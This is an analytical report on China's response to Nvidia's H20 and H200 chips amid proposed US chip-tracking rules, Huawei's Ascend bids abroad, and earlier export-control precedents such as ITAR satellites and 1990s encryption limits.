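Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the CAC's statement. The regulator said that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to include "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. It told Nvidia to explain the H20's "vulnerabilities and backdoors" and submit supporting documents.

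So the tracking proposals were part of the official reason for the summons, although Congress had not passed the bill and no US law required any chip to have a tracking feature. The CAC did not name the experts. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* noted that no public evidence supported the accusation.

Nvidia replied that evening that its chips had no backdoors and no means of remote access or control. It published its "No Backdoors" post in Chinese and English the following week, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported.

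### From the H20 to the H200

Despite the denial, Chinese authorities had by 12 August sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance was strongest for government and national-security work by either state enterprises or private companies.

Washington, as well as Beijing, kept H20 sales from recovering that summer. In late August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that some Chinese customers had received US licences but that Nvidia had not yet shipped any chips under them. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had still not finalised an agreement with the US government to hand over 15% of its H20 revenue from China.

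In September the CAC went beyond discouragement and told companies including Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, an Nvidia workstation chip that can also run AI, and to cancel their orders. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The order did not cover every Nvidia product. The Financial Times removed the word "all" from its account of the order, according to a correction to Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

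On 13 January 2026 BIS allowed case-by-case licences for selling China the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. Researchers cited by Tang and Tran estimated that Chinese customers could buy just under a million H200s under the new policy.

In mid-July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, disclosed that H200 deliveries to China had begun but were very limited, according to Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026). By late August ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received about 10,000 each, although Washington had approved up to 100,000 per company. 快科技's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) also reports that Kress put H200 sales to China below 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue that quarter, or less than $890 million.

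Sales may have picked up after that. Faisal reports $2.4 billion in sales of Nvidia's less advanced chips in China last quarter. That is about 2% of the company's total revenue, though the two figures may not cover the same products.

### Did Beijing fear the chips?

A regulator worried mainly about backdoors would probably have published technical evidence or opened a formal security review. It would also have been strictest about sensitive uses and treated similar chips alike.

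Beijing was strictest about sensitive uses. The August notices singled out government and security work, and the Ministry of State Security had suggested Chinese chips and operating systems for people in key confidential positions. Beijing's security concerns were plausible. The original Chip Security Act allowed for further, unspecified mechanisms, and researchers have since demonstrated location pings on Nvidia's H100, a chip from the same Hopper generation as the H20.

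The rest of the evidence fits less well. A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs puts the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The CAC had treated Micron, an American memory chip maker, much more severely. It opened a formal cybersecurity review of Micron on 31 March 2023 and ruled less than two months later that Micron had failed it. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's chips. Officials had not announced such a review of Nvidia when the CAC summoned the company.

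Beijing's treatment of the H200 is even harder to explain by security concerns. The H200 is also a Hopper chip, and its US licences carry more conditions. The exporter must identify the chips' remote users, and the chips must pass through a US testing laboratory on their way to China so that Washington can collect a 25% tariff. If Beijing were mainly worried about American tampering, the laboratory requirement should have alarmed it, but ByteDance and Tencent still received their chips.

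A location ping would also have revealed little about an H20 that Washington had licensed for sale to China. Still, American monitoring can push China towards its own chips even if nobody finds a backdoor. Tang and Tran argue that stricter conditions on chips or remote access increase a country's counterintelligence concerns and give it a reason to rely on computing it controls. This seems a good explanation for the restrictions on Chinese government systems, but it does little to explain why China lets some companies have a limited number of H200s.

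### Protecting Chinese chipmakers

If Beijing was using security as a pretext to help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, its campaign for domestic chips should have started before the tracking bill, and permission to import should have depended on how well Chinese suppliers were doing. The evidence fits both predictions well.

Chinese chipmakers have been trying to become self-sufficient since the United States began cutting Huawei off from advanced chips and equipment in 2019. In 2024, a year before Cotton's bill, Nvidia cut the H20's price to more than 10% below that of Huawei's Ascend 910B because sales were weak, according to a Reuters report cited by Silicon UK. Huang told investors that year that Nvidia had "a lot more competition in China now", the South China Morning Post reported.

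The import rules also look more like industrial policy than security policy. Beijing has reportedly made some approvals for foreign chips conditional on minimum purchases of Chinese ones, under what Tang and Tran call a "70:30" ratio. Such a rule guarantees orders for Chinese suppliers while letting companies buy the Nvidia chips they badly need. It does not protect against a backdoor, since buying Huawei chips as well does not make a compromised H200 any safer.

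In September 2025, Huawei announced its long-term plans for faster AI chips a day after news of the CAC's order against the RTX Pro 6000D, according to Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025). The timing was convenient for Huawei, but it could be a coincidence, because companies schedule big announcements well in advance.

American officials also gave Beijing a different reason to turn against the H20. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly described it as an outdated chip whose sale could help limit Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs says Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after these remarks. The remarks and the tracking proposals came within weeks of each other, so their effects are very hard to separate.

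Chinese companies themselves kept trying to get Nvidia chips. They had tested the RTX Pro 6000D with Nvidia's server suppliers before the CAC stopped them. Smugglers also continued to find customers. Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 is more than 20 times the number of H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received by August 2026. Chinese developers also rented Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, where American authorities and suppliers have more influence than in China. Companies that were seriously worried about American control would have been reluctant to train their best models there.

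### Bargaining with Washington

Beijing might instead have restricted Nvidia to gain leverage in trade talks. If so, China would probably add restrictions around the time of negotiations and relax them when it gets something in return.

On 15 September 2025, the second day of talks between American and Chinese officials in Madrid, China announced that Nvidia had broken Chinese antitrust law. The ruling concerned Nvidia's 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox, according to Bloomberg's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025). The order to cancel RTX Pro 6000D purchases became public two days later. Neither the Mellanox purchase nor the antitrust law concerned chip tracking.

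The first H200 deliveries also came within about two months of President Trump's May 2026 summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing. Tang and Tran had suggested in February that China might use H200 imports to bargain, or might equally have been giving its own institutions time to coordinate. A shortage of computing power would be another reason for China to let in some chips that summer.

Bargaining is a weaker explanation for the long decline in Nvidia's sales. Washington allowed the H20 back and then offered the much better H200, but Beijing accepted only small numbers. China's commerce ministry denied that it had asked for the H20's return. If Beijing mostly wanted to trade market access for American concessions, it would presumably have granted more access by now.

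The main reason China rejected Nvidia's chips was to protect domestic chipmakers. The CAC probably also had real concerns about government computers, and other officials may have hoped to use Nvidia in the trade talks. The tracking bill gave the regulator a convenient public argument and may have made it act sooner. But even without the bill, Beijing would have wanted to support Huawei, resented Lutnick's remarks, and seen years of American export controls as a warning against depending on Nvidia.

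### Huawei's claim to have passed Nvidia

In September 2026 Huawei's chairman, Xu Zhijun, said that Ascend had passed Nvidia in sales and market share in China, DIGITIMES reported. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Xu based the claim on data available to Huawei and acknowledged that reliable figures for Nvidia's share were hard to collect. Huawei has an obvious interest in saying this, but the claim is easy to believe because Bernstein forecast a 50% share for Huawei and 8% for Nvidia.

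Xu's explanation was that Chinese chips were less powerful than imported ones but customers could count on getting them. He also said that people in China would not accept outsiders deciding which products they could have. Both points are complaints about export controls. A buyer who had lost access to the H20 in April 2025 and regained it in July had good reason to want a supplier whose shipments Washington couldn't interrupt.

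Nvidia's market share in China also understates how much Chinese companies use its chips. It leaves out the chips they rent in Malaysia and other countries, and official sales figures leave out smuggled ones. Analysts cited in AP's *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) say Chinese developers still often train models on American chips. Ascend can therefore outsell Nvidia in China even if many of its customers would have preferred Nvidia.

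### The budgets for 2027

Chinese technology companies are also planning to spend less on Nvidia abroad. On 2 December 2026, Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic chips. Four people familiar with the matter attributed this to new US restrictions. The main restriction is the November rule on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. The report, carried by AsiaOne as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), does not mention location tracking as a reason.

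Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (more than $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. It is considering moving as much as half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers, and would move most of it if it lost access to Nvidia completely. Alibaba had planned to spend even more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware abroad. None of the three companies has settled on an amount, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

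The companies are switching to non-US chips because the US government is cutting off their access to American ones. A tracking law would still let lawful buyers purchase American chips.

The money will be split between Huawei and other Chinese chip designers. Tencent may buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it has invested in, but expects Huawei to remain its largest Chinese supplier. Alibaba plans to spend more on its own chip unit, T-Head. ByteDance plans to spend more on chips it designs itself and on chips from Huawei and Cambricon.

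Some of the money may not go to chips at all. Chinese factories cannot meet demand, and TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers because of the US rules. Three of Reuters' sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to grow more slowly, and one expects Tencent's overall spending to fall. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the November rule, "It sets everyone back in China", which suggests he is not pleased to lose Nvidia's chips.

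### How far other countries resemble China

Tracking is meant to keep chips out of China. A working location check on smuggled Nvidia chips could expose a Chinese company's supplier and cut off its next delivery. An honest Malaysian operator has no such worry, so even if fear of tracking had driven away every Chinese buyer, Malaysian buyers would not necessarily leave.

Chinese buyers also give up less by choosing Huawei than licensed buyers in Saudi Arabia do. The best Nvidia chip that the January policy opened to Chinese buyers is the H200, and analysts told ABC News that Huawei's Ascend 950 series was roughly comparable to it by some measures. A licensed Saudi buyer can get Nvidia's far more powerful B300, and so would have to dislike tracking much more than a Chinese buyer to choose Huawei.

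The Chinese government can also decide which chips its companies buy. The CAC could tell Alibaba to cancel its orders for the RTX Pro 6000D whether or not Alibaba believed the chip was unsafe. Beijing was willing to impose this burden partly because Chinese chipmakers would benefit. Malaysia and the Gulf states have no comparable chipmakers to protect, and the accelerator designers in South Korea and Europe are far smaller than Huawei.

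Other governments could copy the CAC's argument. The regulator questioned a chip that no tracking law covered, citing only a bill and some remarks by American experts, and it mentioned remote shutdown alongside tracking as if they belonged together. A security agency in Europe or Asia could do the same to keep Nvidia chips out of a defence ministry, or to help a local supplier win a government contract. A US law that required tracking would make the argument more persuasive.

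So far there is little sign that China's accusation has put off buyers elsewhere. For the quarter that ended in October 2026, more than a year after the CAC's warning, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, with only a small part of it from China. But many of the buyers were American, and Congress had not yet made tracking compulsory, so the figure can't show how foreign buyers would respond to a law.

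## Huawei's bids outside China and what prompted them

Huawei has been trying to sell Ascend chips abroad since at least 2025, but no export has been confirmed. Egypt and Malaysia have come closest to buying. Both were considering Huawei in the late summer of 2026, while the Chip Security Act was still a bill, so neither could have been reacting to a US tracking mandate. At most, they were anticipating one or acting on broader distrust of American suppliers that a mandate might make worse.

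### Offers that found no buyer

In May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would run Huawei Ascend servers on a national scale, with 3,000 chips by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later without explanation, Bloomberg reported. American pressure is the most likely reason for the withdrawal, because BIS had warned against using Ascend chips less than a week before her speech. The Chip Security Act was only days old, so Malaysia could hardly have planned a national project in response to it.

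The same year, Huawei offered a couple of thousand processors to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia. According to Stan, it offered only its second-best model because it couldn't make enough of the better 910C. No sale followed. This isn't surprising in the Gulf, where a couple of thousand older Huawei chips would have been a poor substitute for the Nvidia chips that Washington approved for G42 and Humain that November, whether or not those came with tracking.

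Huawei's plans for South Korea and Latin America are vaguer. It promoted the Ascend 950 series at an event in South Korea in 2025, but no Korean buyer has come forward. In June 2026 the head of its Latin American cloud business, Mark Chen, said Huawei was studying whether to run the new chips in its own cloud services there. He gave no timeline and described the 950 family as "still in the early stages" of deployment in China (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

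Under Chen's plan, customers would rent computing power from Huawei instead of buying Ascend chips, which makes it easy to try Huawei and to leave. Chen spoke in Rio de Janeiro five months before Washington imposed its licence rule on Brazil. The rule may since have made a Chinese cloud more attractive to Brazilian companies, but Huawei was already interested in the region.

### Egypt's tender

Egypt invited bids for government AI data centres, and Bloomberg reported Huawei's offer on 26 August 2026. Huawei proposed 1,408 chips from its 950 series for training models, and another 600, from either the 950 series or the older 910B, for running trained models in two smaller clusters. Huawei promised to build everything in 12 months.

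This order is small in terms of computing power. At 2 PFLOPS each, 2,008 Huawei 950DT chips would match about 297 Nvidia B300s (2,008 × 2 ÷ 13.5). The training chips alone would match about 209. Bloomberg estimated that the order was equivalent to a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips.

The data centres would serve the military, surveillance and other parts of government, according to the Bloomberg report, which the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah carried in Arabic. Huawei's partner in the bid is iFlytek, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2019. In a 102-page presentation, the two companies offer systems that recognise people and vehicles using a national population database, and a platform that shows a whole city on one screen.

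A government buying such a system has more reason than a commercial cloud company to avoid American oversight, including location checks. But since 2023 Egypt has needed American approval to import AI chips, so Washington could already attach conditions to a sale. Bloomberg reported that it was unclear whether the American counter-offer would restrict particular uses. If Egypt feared a ban on using Nvidia chips for surveillance, dropping the location check would not have eased that concern.

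Huawei also had ordinary commercial and diplomatic advantages. It has worked in Egypt for decades, and in June 2026 the Egyptian government opened a data and cloud centre that Huawei and PowerChina had built, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. President Xi Jinping was about to visit Cairo for the first time in ten years. American AI companies had not targeted Egypt as a market. The Egyptians may have had no serious American package to compare with Huawei's until the State Department learned of the bid and approached Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about a rival one.

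Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, argues that Huawei would build faster and probably more cheaply than any American alternative. The speed claim is plausible, since a Huawei order needs no American export licence in practice, even if BIS thinks it should. The price claim is harder to believe. At the prices quoted earlier, Huawei's 2,008 chips would cost about $74 million and 297 B300s about $12 million, so Huawei would have to discount its chips by more than 80% to match. It might do so for a prestigious first sale, or make up the difference on construction and software, but the terms of the bid are not public.

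### The Nvidia centre that Egypt announced instead

Xi and President Abdel Fattah al-Sissi promised to strengthen cooperation on AI but signed no agreement, according to an AFP report in Estado de Minas, *Egito pretende construir centro de dados de IA de US$ 1 bilhão* (2026). On 3 September the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reported that the communications minister, Raafat Hindi, had discussed a zone for data centres and AI with a company called Hika Data and an American consortium.

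Six days later Hindi announced a $1 billion data centre that would use Nvidia technology. It is supposed to reach 200 megawatts eventually, but the first phase is 20 megawatts and will cost $200 million over three years. None of the three companies behind it is American. Vodafone Business will supply cloud services and customers, the African technology group Cassava will run the centre and rent out the GPUs, and Egypt's Elsewedy Electric will handle power and construction. They signed their agreements in Cairo on 8 September, according to *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre* (Williams, 2026).

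Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, presents the deal for an Nvidia centre in Egypt as an American victory. The deal is good for Nvidia, but it doesn't decide the tender Huawei bid on. The Nvidia centre will rent computing power to customers, while Huawei bid to build systems for the Egyptian state. There is no public sign that Egypt has awarded that contract, so it could still buy from Huawei as well.

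More American business has followed. In late September the communications ministry was preparing a memorandum with Nvidia on computing, skills and start-ups (Whitehead, *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups*, 2026). In November the American company Aedan Looking Glass and the Saudi-backed developer Magnom Properties announced a $750 million AI data centre in Egypt's new capital (XOL Africa, *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital*, 2026). But a memorandum is not a purchase order, and announced data centres are often scaled back or delayed.

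If half of the $200 million for the first phase of the Nvidia centre went on B300s at $40,000 each, it would buy 2,500 of them, with more than eight times the computing power that Huawei offered. Egypt welcomed the project after US lawmakers had moved to attach the tracking bill to the annual defence bill. The prospect of tracking evidently didn't stop Egypt from wanting Nvidia chips for commercial use, though it might be more wary of tracking in its army's computers.

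### Malaysia's project to control its own data

On 7 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) government AI project. State-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. If Malaysia went ahead, it would be the first foreign government known to have formally chosen Chinese accelerators over American ones.

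Malaysia was considering Huawei's Ascend 910C, not the newer 950 series. Stan (2026) reports in *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports* that nothing had been signed, and Wang (2026) writes in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that the number of chips was unclear. Malaysia has not announced a supplier since.

The project's stated purpose is to give Malaysia more control over national data. Buying Huawei chips is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Who can read the data depends mostly on who runs the data centre, who holds the encryption keys and whose software is on the machines. Telekom Malaysia could also keep the data in Malaysia using Nvidia chips. Wanting control is a better reason to avoid renting from an American cloud company than to avoid buying American accelerators, though politicians may not make that distinction.

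One person familiar with the Malaysian government's discussions said the government regarded the choice as purely commercial, according to the Bloomberg report, which the Ukrainian site InternetUA carried in translation. Commercial reasons could include price, financing or Huawei giving local companies more of the work. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said that he doesn't want Malaysia to be only a consumer of foreign technology, and his government has encouraged local telecoms companies to offer AI systems with foreign partners. A government would also describe the choice as commercial if it wanted to avoid offending Washington.

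Malaysia already trusts Huawei with sensitive work. In July 2026, with Anwar present, its National Cyber Security Agency signed a memorandum with the company on state cryptography and the use of AI in defence networks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Inks Deal for Crypto Tools and Infrastructure Build-out with Malaysian Government* (2026). A government comfortable with this has little reason to reject Huawei's accelerators on security grounds.

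The American licence rule for Malaysia came two months after Bloomberg's report, so it can't explain the original interest in Huawei, but it may help explain why Malaysia has gone quiet. Malaysia's data-centre industry now depends on licences from BIS, which also warned against using the 910C, so angering the agency over one government project would be risky.

### The six attempts compared

| Market | Date | Quantity | Status | Reasons given | Tracking mentioned? | Other likely causes |
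|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, first announcement | May 2025 | 3,000 by 2026 | Minister's office retracted it after a day | National AI capacity | No | Existing ties with Huawei |
| Gulf and Southeast Asia | 2025 | A couple of thousand | No known sale | None public | No | Huawei's search for foreign customers; uncertain access to US chips |
| South Korea | 2025 | None stated | No known buyer | None public | No | Huawei's search for foreign customers |
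| Latin America | June 2026 | None stated | Under study, for Huawei's own cloud | None from customers | No | Existing cloud business |
| Egypt | August 2026 | 2,008 | No public award; separate Nvidia centre announced | Military, surveillance and other government uses | No | Delivery time, diplomacy, possible subsidy, US licences |
| Malaysia, government AI project | September 2026 | Unclear | No decision announced | Control of national data; "purely commercial" | No | Price or financing, local partners, existing ties |

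Huawei seems to have taken the initiative in at least three of these cases. It approached the Gulf and Southeast Asian buyers, promoted its chips in South Korea and suggested using them in Latin America. These cases are evidence of Huawei's ambitions, but little evidence of what customers dislike about Nvidia. Egypt and Malaysia are more informative because each had its own project and needed a supplier.

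Tracking doesn't appear in the last two accounts, but this is only weak evidence that it played no part. Neither government publicly explained its thinking, and Bloomberg relied on documents and unnamed people. An Egyptian official could have worried about the Chip Security Act without telling anyone who spoke to a reporter.

The prospect of a tracking law could also have helped Nvidia for a while. Since the first requirement could take a year to arrive, a buyer who wanted Nvidia chips but disliked tracking would do better to order early than to switch to Huawei. But a ministry choosing a system for the next ten years might avoid Nvidia from the start. Huawei's bids can show only the orders Nvidia lost, not those that buyers placed early.

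The cases do provide a baseline. Governments were willing to consider Huawei before any tracking mandate, for reasons that would remain if Congress dropped the bill. If more of them consider Huawei after the law passes, tracking may not explain the whole increase, because Huawei is also increasing its output and would probably make more offers anyway. A fairer test would be whether Huawei wins a larger share of the tenders in which buyers have a real American alternative.

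### How the bids compare with Nvidia's sales

Huawei's whole offer to Egypt has about 0.4% of the computing power of the 70,000 GB300s that the US government approved for G42 and Humain, if a GB300 counts as one B300. It would have about 1% of the computing power of the 27,000 GPUs that Humain and Nvidia announced in October.

The Malaysian project is larger, but its $494 million budget, only part of which would go on chips, is still tiny next to Nvidia's revenue. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia takes in that much from all customers, including Americans, in about nine hours. If foreign buyers accounted for only a quarter of that revenue, a share chosen purely for illustration, Nvidia would take in the same amount from them in about a day and a half.

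Losing both projects would therefore barely show in Nvidia's accounts. The critics' argument matters only if these orders lead to much bigger ones.

### How a small order could become a foothold

Critics can reply that the first order matters because of what can follow. Adeli points out that a company that supplies the chips may also provide the software, technical support, maintenance and next generation of hardware, gradually building a whole system around the original purchase. Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026) argues that the value to Huawei lies in the precedent, and compares it with the company's rise from near obscurity in network equipment. A working data centre in Cairo would let Huawei show other governments that it can deliver abroad.

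This is a reasonable worry. Huawei is also courting Kenya's government. The Biden administration promoted an American data centre there as a model, but the project has stalled. Kenya's government may now care more about whether a supplier will finish a data centre than about whether it has the fastest chip.

But Huawei's success in network equipment depended on selling large quantities at low prices. It currently has too few accelerators for its customers in China, and its computing power costs far more per unit than Nvidia's. Lee also describes Chinese technology deals in the Middle East as broad but shallow. Chinese companies have signed dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018, many of them for surveillance and smart cities, and the largest with a published value was a $206 million joint venture. Huawei agreed in 2020 to develop Arabic-language AI with Saudi Arabia,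 but five years later Humain still wanted 600,000 accelerators from Nvidia.

Growth would also take time. The Egyptian order would have to grow about 118-fold to match the 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 alone. Huawei's sales to Egypt would reach that level in nearly seven years if they doubled every year, or in a little over four if they tripled. Both rates are possible in a young market, but Huawei's current shortages would make them hard to sustain.

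The first good sign of a foothold would be a second, much larger order from the same government, made while a licensed American offer was available. Orders from Egyptian banks, universities or start-ups would be stronger evidence, because they would suggest that local developers had begun writing code for Huawei's software. The foothold would not have grown if the ministry bought its 2,008 chips and everyone else in Cairo rented Nvidia GPUs from Cassava.

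To show that tracking caused such orders, critics would also need an example of a buyer who dropped an Nvidia order after the requirement took effect and cited the requirement as the reason. A buyer who returned to American chips once Washington offered a lighter check would be almost as good evidence.

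## What earlier US security rules did to export sales

No tracking law has taken effect, so no buyer can yet have dropped an Nvidia order because of one. But foreign customers have had reasons to distrust technology suppliers before, and there are records of what they bought afterwards. They distrusted American commercial satellites, encryption software, and the cloud services and network equipment that came under suspicion in 2013. Governments later distrusted Huawei when choosing equipment for 5G mobile networks.

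### Satellites without American parts

The satellite industry offers the best precedent for the "tracking-free" chips Flynn warned about in DQIndia. After Congress tightened the export rules for satellites in 1999, a French manufacturer began selling models it called "ITAR-free", referring to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules for exporting weapons.

The US government treated commercial satellites as weapons for most of the period from 1976 to 1996, when it moved them to the Commerce Department's looser rules. Two American companies then allegedly helped China work out why Chinese rockets carrying their satellites had failed. Congress put satellites back under ITAR, the US arms export rules, where they stayed until 2014 (Hoffner, 2020, *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*).

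ITAR made American satellites slow and awkward to buy. A manufacturer needed approval to discuss technical details with its customer, to arrange insurance and to ship the satellite to its launch site, according to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*. The rules also applied to foreign satellites that contained American parts. No other country's rules worked this way, according to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012). A European company that wanted to use a Chinese rocket therefore had to leave American parts out of its satellite. Chinese rockets were attractive because China's launch bids could be as much as 40% below those of Western competitors, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*.

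American manufacturers lost market share after 1999, but the size of the loss depends on the measure. The table combines figures from The Space Review, from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), and from the Satellite Industry Association, as reported by Flight International.

| Measure of US share | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
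| Communications satellites launched, all orbits | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Communications satellites launched, geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (by 2006) | The Space Review |
| Communications satellite business | 75% (ten-year average) | 45% (2000) | Flight International |

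The geostationary figure is probably the best guide to competitiveness, because these large satellites take the most money and technology to build. It fell by 10 points, about half as much as the revenue share.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's study also drew on a survey in which companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales because of the rules from 2003 to 2006, about 17% of what the industry sold abroad. The State Department refused fewer than 1% of licence applications in those years, and the companies blamed most of the loss on delay.

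Those reported losses are too small to explain the whole decline. They average $588 million a year, about 6% of the roughly $10 billion that satellite makers took in worldwide each year, while the US share of revenue fell by 21 points. Companies may not have counted contracts they never bid for, or sales lost to competitors that the rules had helped to create. Still, the industry's lobbying figure looks high. The Aerospace Industries Association put the lost revenue at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, according to SpaceWar, an annual rate more than three times the survey's.

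Critics of the satellite rules could name customers who had left, unlike the opponents of chip tracking. In 2003 the operator Arabsat ordered two satellites from Europe's Astrium instead of Lockheed Martin, its usual supplier, mainly because it feared that export rules would delay delivery. Telesat Canada also went to Astrium after tiring of the red tape. In Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008), an executive at Com Dev, which makes satellite components, said the company had reduced its dependence on US suppliers because "the delays in getting licenses are unacceptable".

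Delay was still a problem years later. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), one company said foreign customers were surprised to hear that a licence could add six months to an order, and another called itself their "supplier of last choice". Exporters reported losing between $988 million and $2 billion from 2009 to 2012. They stood to gain from looser rules, but their complaints were specific.

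Hoffner thinks people blame ITAR for too much. The US share of satellite revenue was recovering by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, higher than before 1999, while satellites were still under ITAR. The worst years for American manufacturers coincided with the dot-com crash, when the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt. The industry also records revenue in the year of launch, often at least three years after the order, and the first "ITAR-free" satellite did not launch until April 2005.

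The label turned out to be wrong. In 2013 the manufacturer, by then called Thales Alenia Space, announced that American suppliers had been misclassifying controlled parts as commercial since about 2000, SpaceNews reported. The manufacturer had already dropped the product line.

Hoffner is right that ITAR didn't drive American companies out of the market. But the recovery in revenue is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the figures include satellites that governments bought, and the Pentagon's orders don't depend on export rules. Because of the lag between order and launch, most of the satellites counted in 2002–06 were ordered after Congress had changed the law. American companies probably lost a moderate number of sales because of the rules, mostly through delay.

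The Space Review puts lost sales since 1999 at $2.5 billion to $6 billion, with Chinese orders accounting for half or more. When the US government loosened the rules in 2014, Congress kept the ban on exports to China (Wolf 2014, *Space Export Controls Update*).

Sellers could market "tracking-free" chips much as they marketed "ITAR-free" satellites, but the burdens on the buyer are very different. Under ITAR, a satellite operator could wait months before its supplier was allowed to answer a technical question. A location ping happens after the chips have arrived, and it doesn't stop Nvidia's engineers from talking to the customer.

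### Encryption and the Clipper chip

In the early 1990s the US government also treated strong encryption as a weapon. American companies generally needed a munitions licence to export products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. A 40-bit key gave little protection. In January 1997 a student at Berkeley broke one in three and a half hours with a network of 250 computers. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times as many as a 40-bit key.

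Foreign companies sold the stronger encryption products that US companies could not export. Denning (1997), in *Encryption Policy and Market Trends*, cites a survey that found 570 foreign encryption products at the end of 1996. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 from 35 countries by May 1999, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that opposed the export limits, paid for part of this research.

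The count shows that buyers had alternatives, but not how many chose them, because it gives an obscure program the same weight as one that every bank uses. The best example of an actual loss is Brokat, a German company that offered stronger encryption than German banks could get in American web browsers. It won half of the European internet-banking market. Encryption brought in 10% or less of its revenue, so the export limits had given it a way into a much larger business. But Brokat went bankrupt in 2001 after the dot-com crash.

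Some foreign customers kept their American software and got stronger encryption elsewhere. Users of Netscape's or Microsoft's 40-bit browser, for example, could install a foreign-made plug-in that added 128-bit encryption. The Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) found in 1996 that American software still dominated world markets but sometimes lost sales to foreign products that only appeared to be stronger.

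The predicted losses were much larger than any that were measured. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, warned that the encryption limits could cost the United States up to $96 billion over five years (McCullagh, 1998, *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*). Its estimate included indirect effects such as slower growth in online shopping. Encryption made up only 1–3% of the software market at the time. In January 2000 the government greatly simplified encryption exports (Bureau of Export Administration, *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, 2001), so nobody could test the forecast over the full five years.

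Lost sales also overstate the harm to the economy as a whole. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* measures that harm by the lost gains from trade, which are usually only a fraction of the lost exports. The people and factories that would have served the foreign customer can usually make something else. Nvidia's shareholders would still lose money, but the smaller loss to the overall economy matters for policy.

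The Clipper chip, which Nvidia cites as a warning, was a separate policy. In 1993 the government proposed a chip that would encrypt phone calls. The government would keep copies of the keys so that officials with legal authority could listen in. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the chip in 1994. Only one commercial phone ever used it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

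Clipper is poor evidence about exports because there were hardly any Clipper products for foreigners to refuse. The Economic Strategy Institute predicted that a wider system of government-held keys would raise the losses to $140 billion. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the government gave up on such a system because the industry warned of lost global growth. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the warnings were correct.

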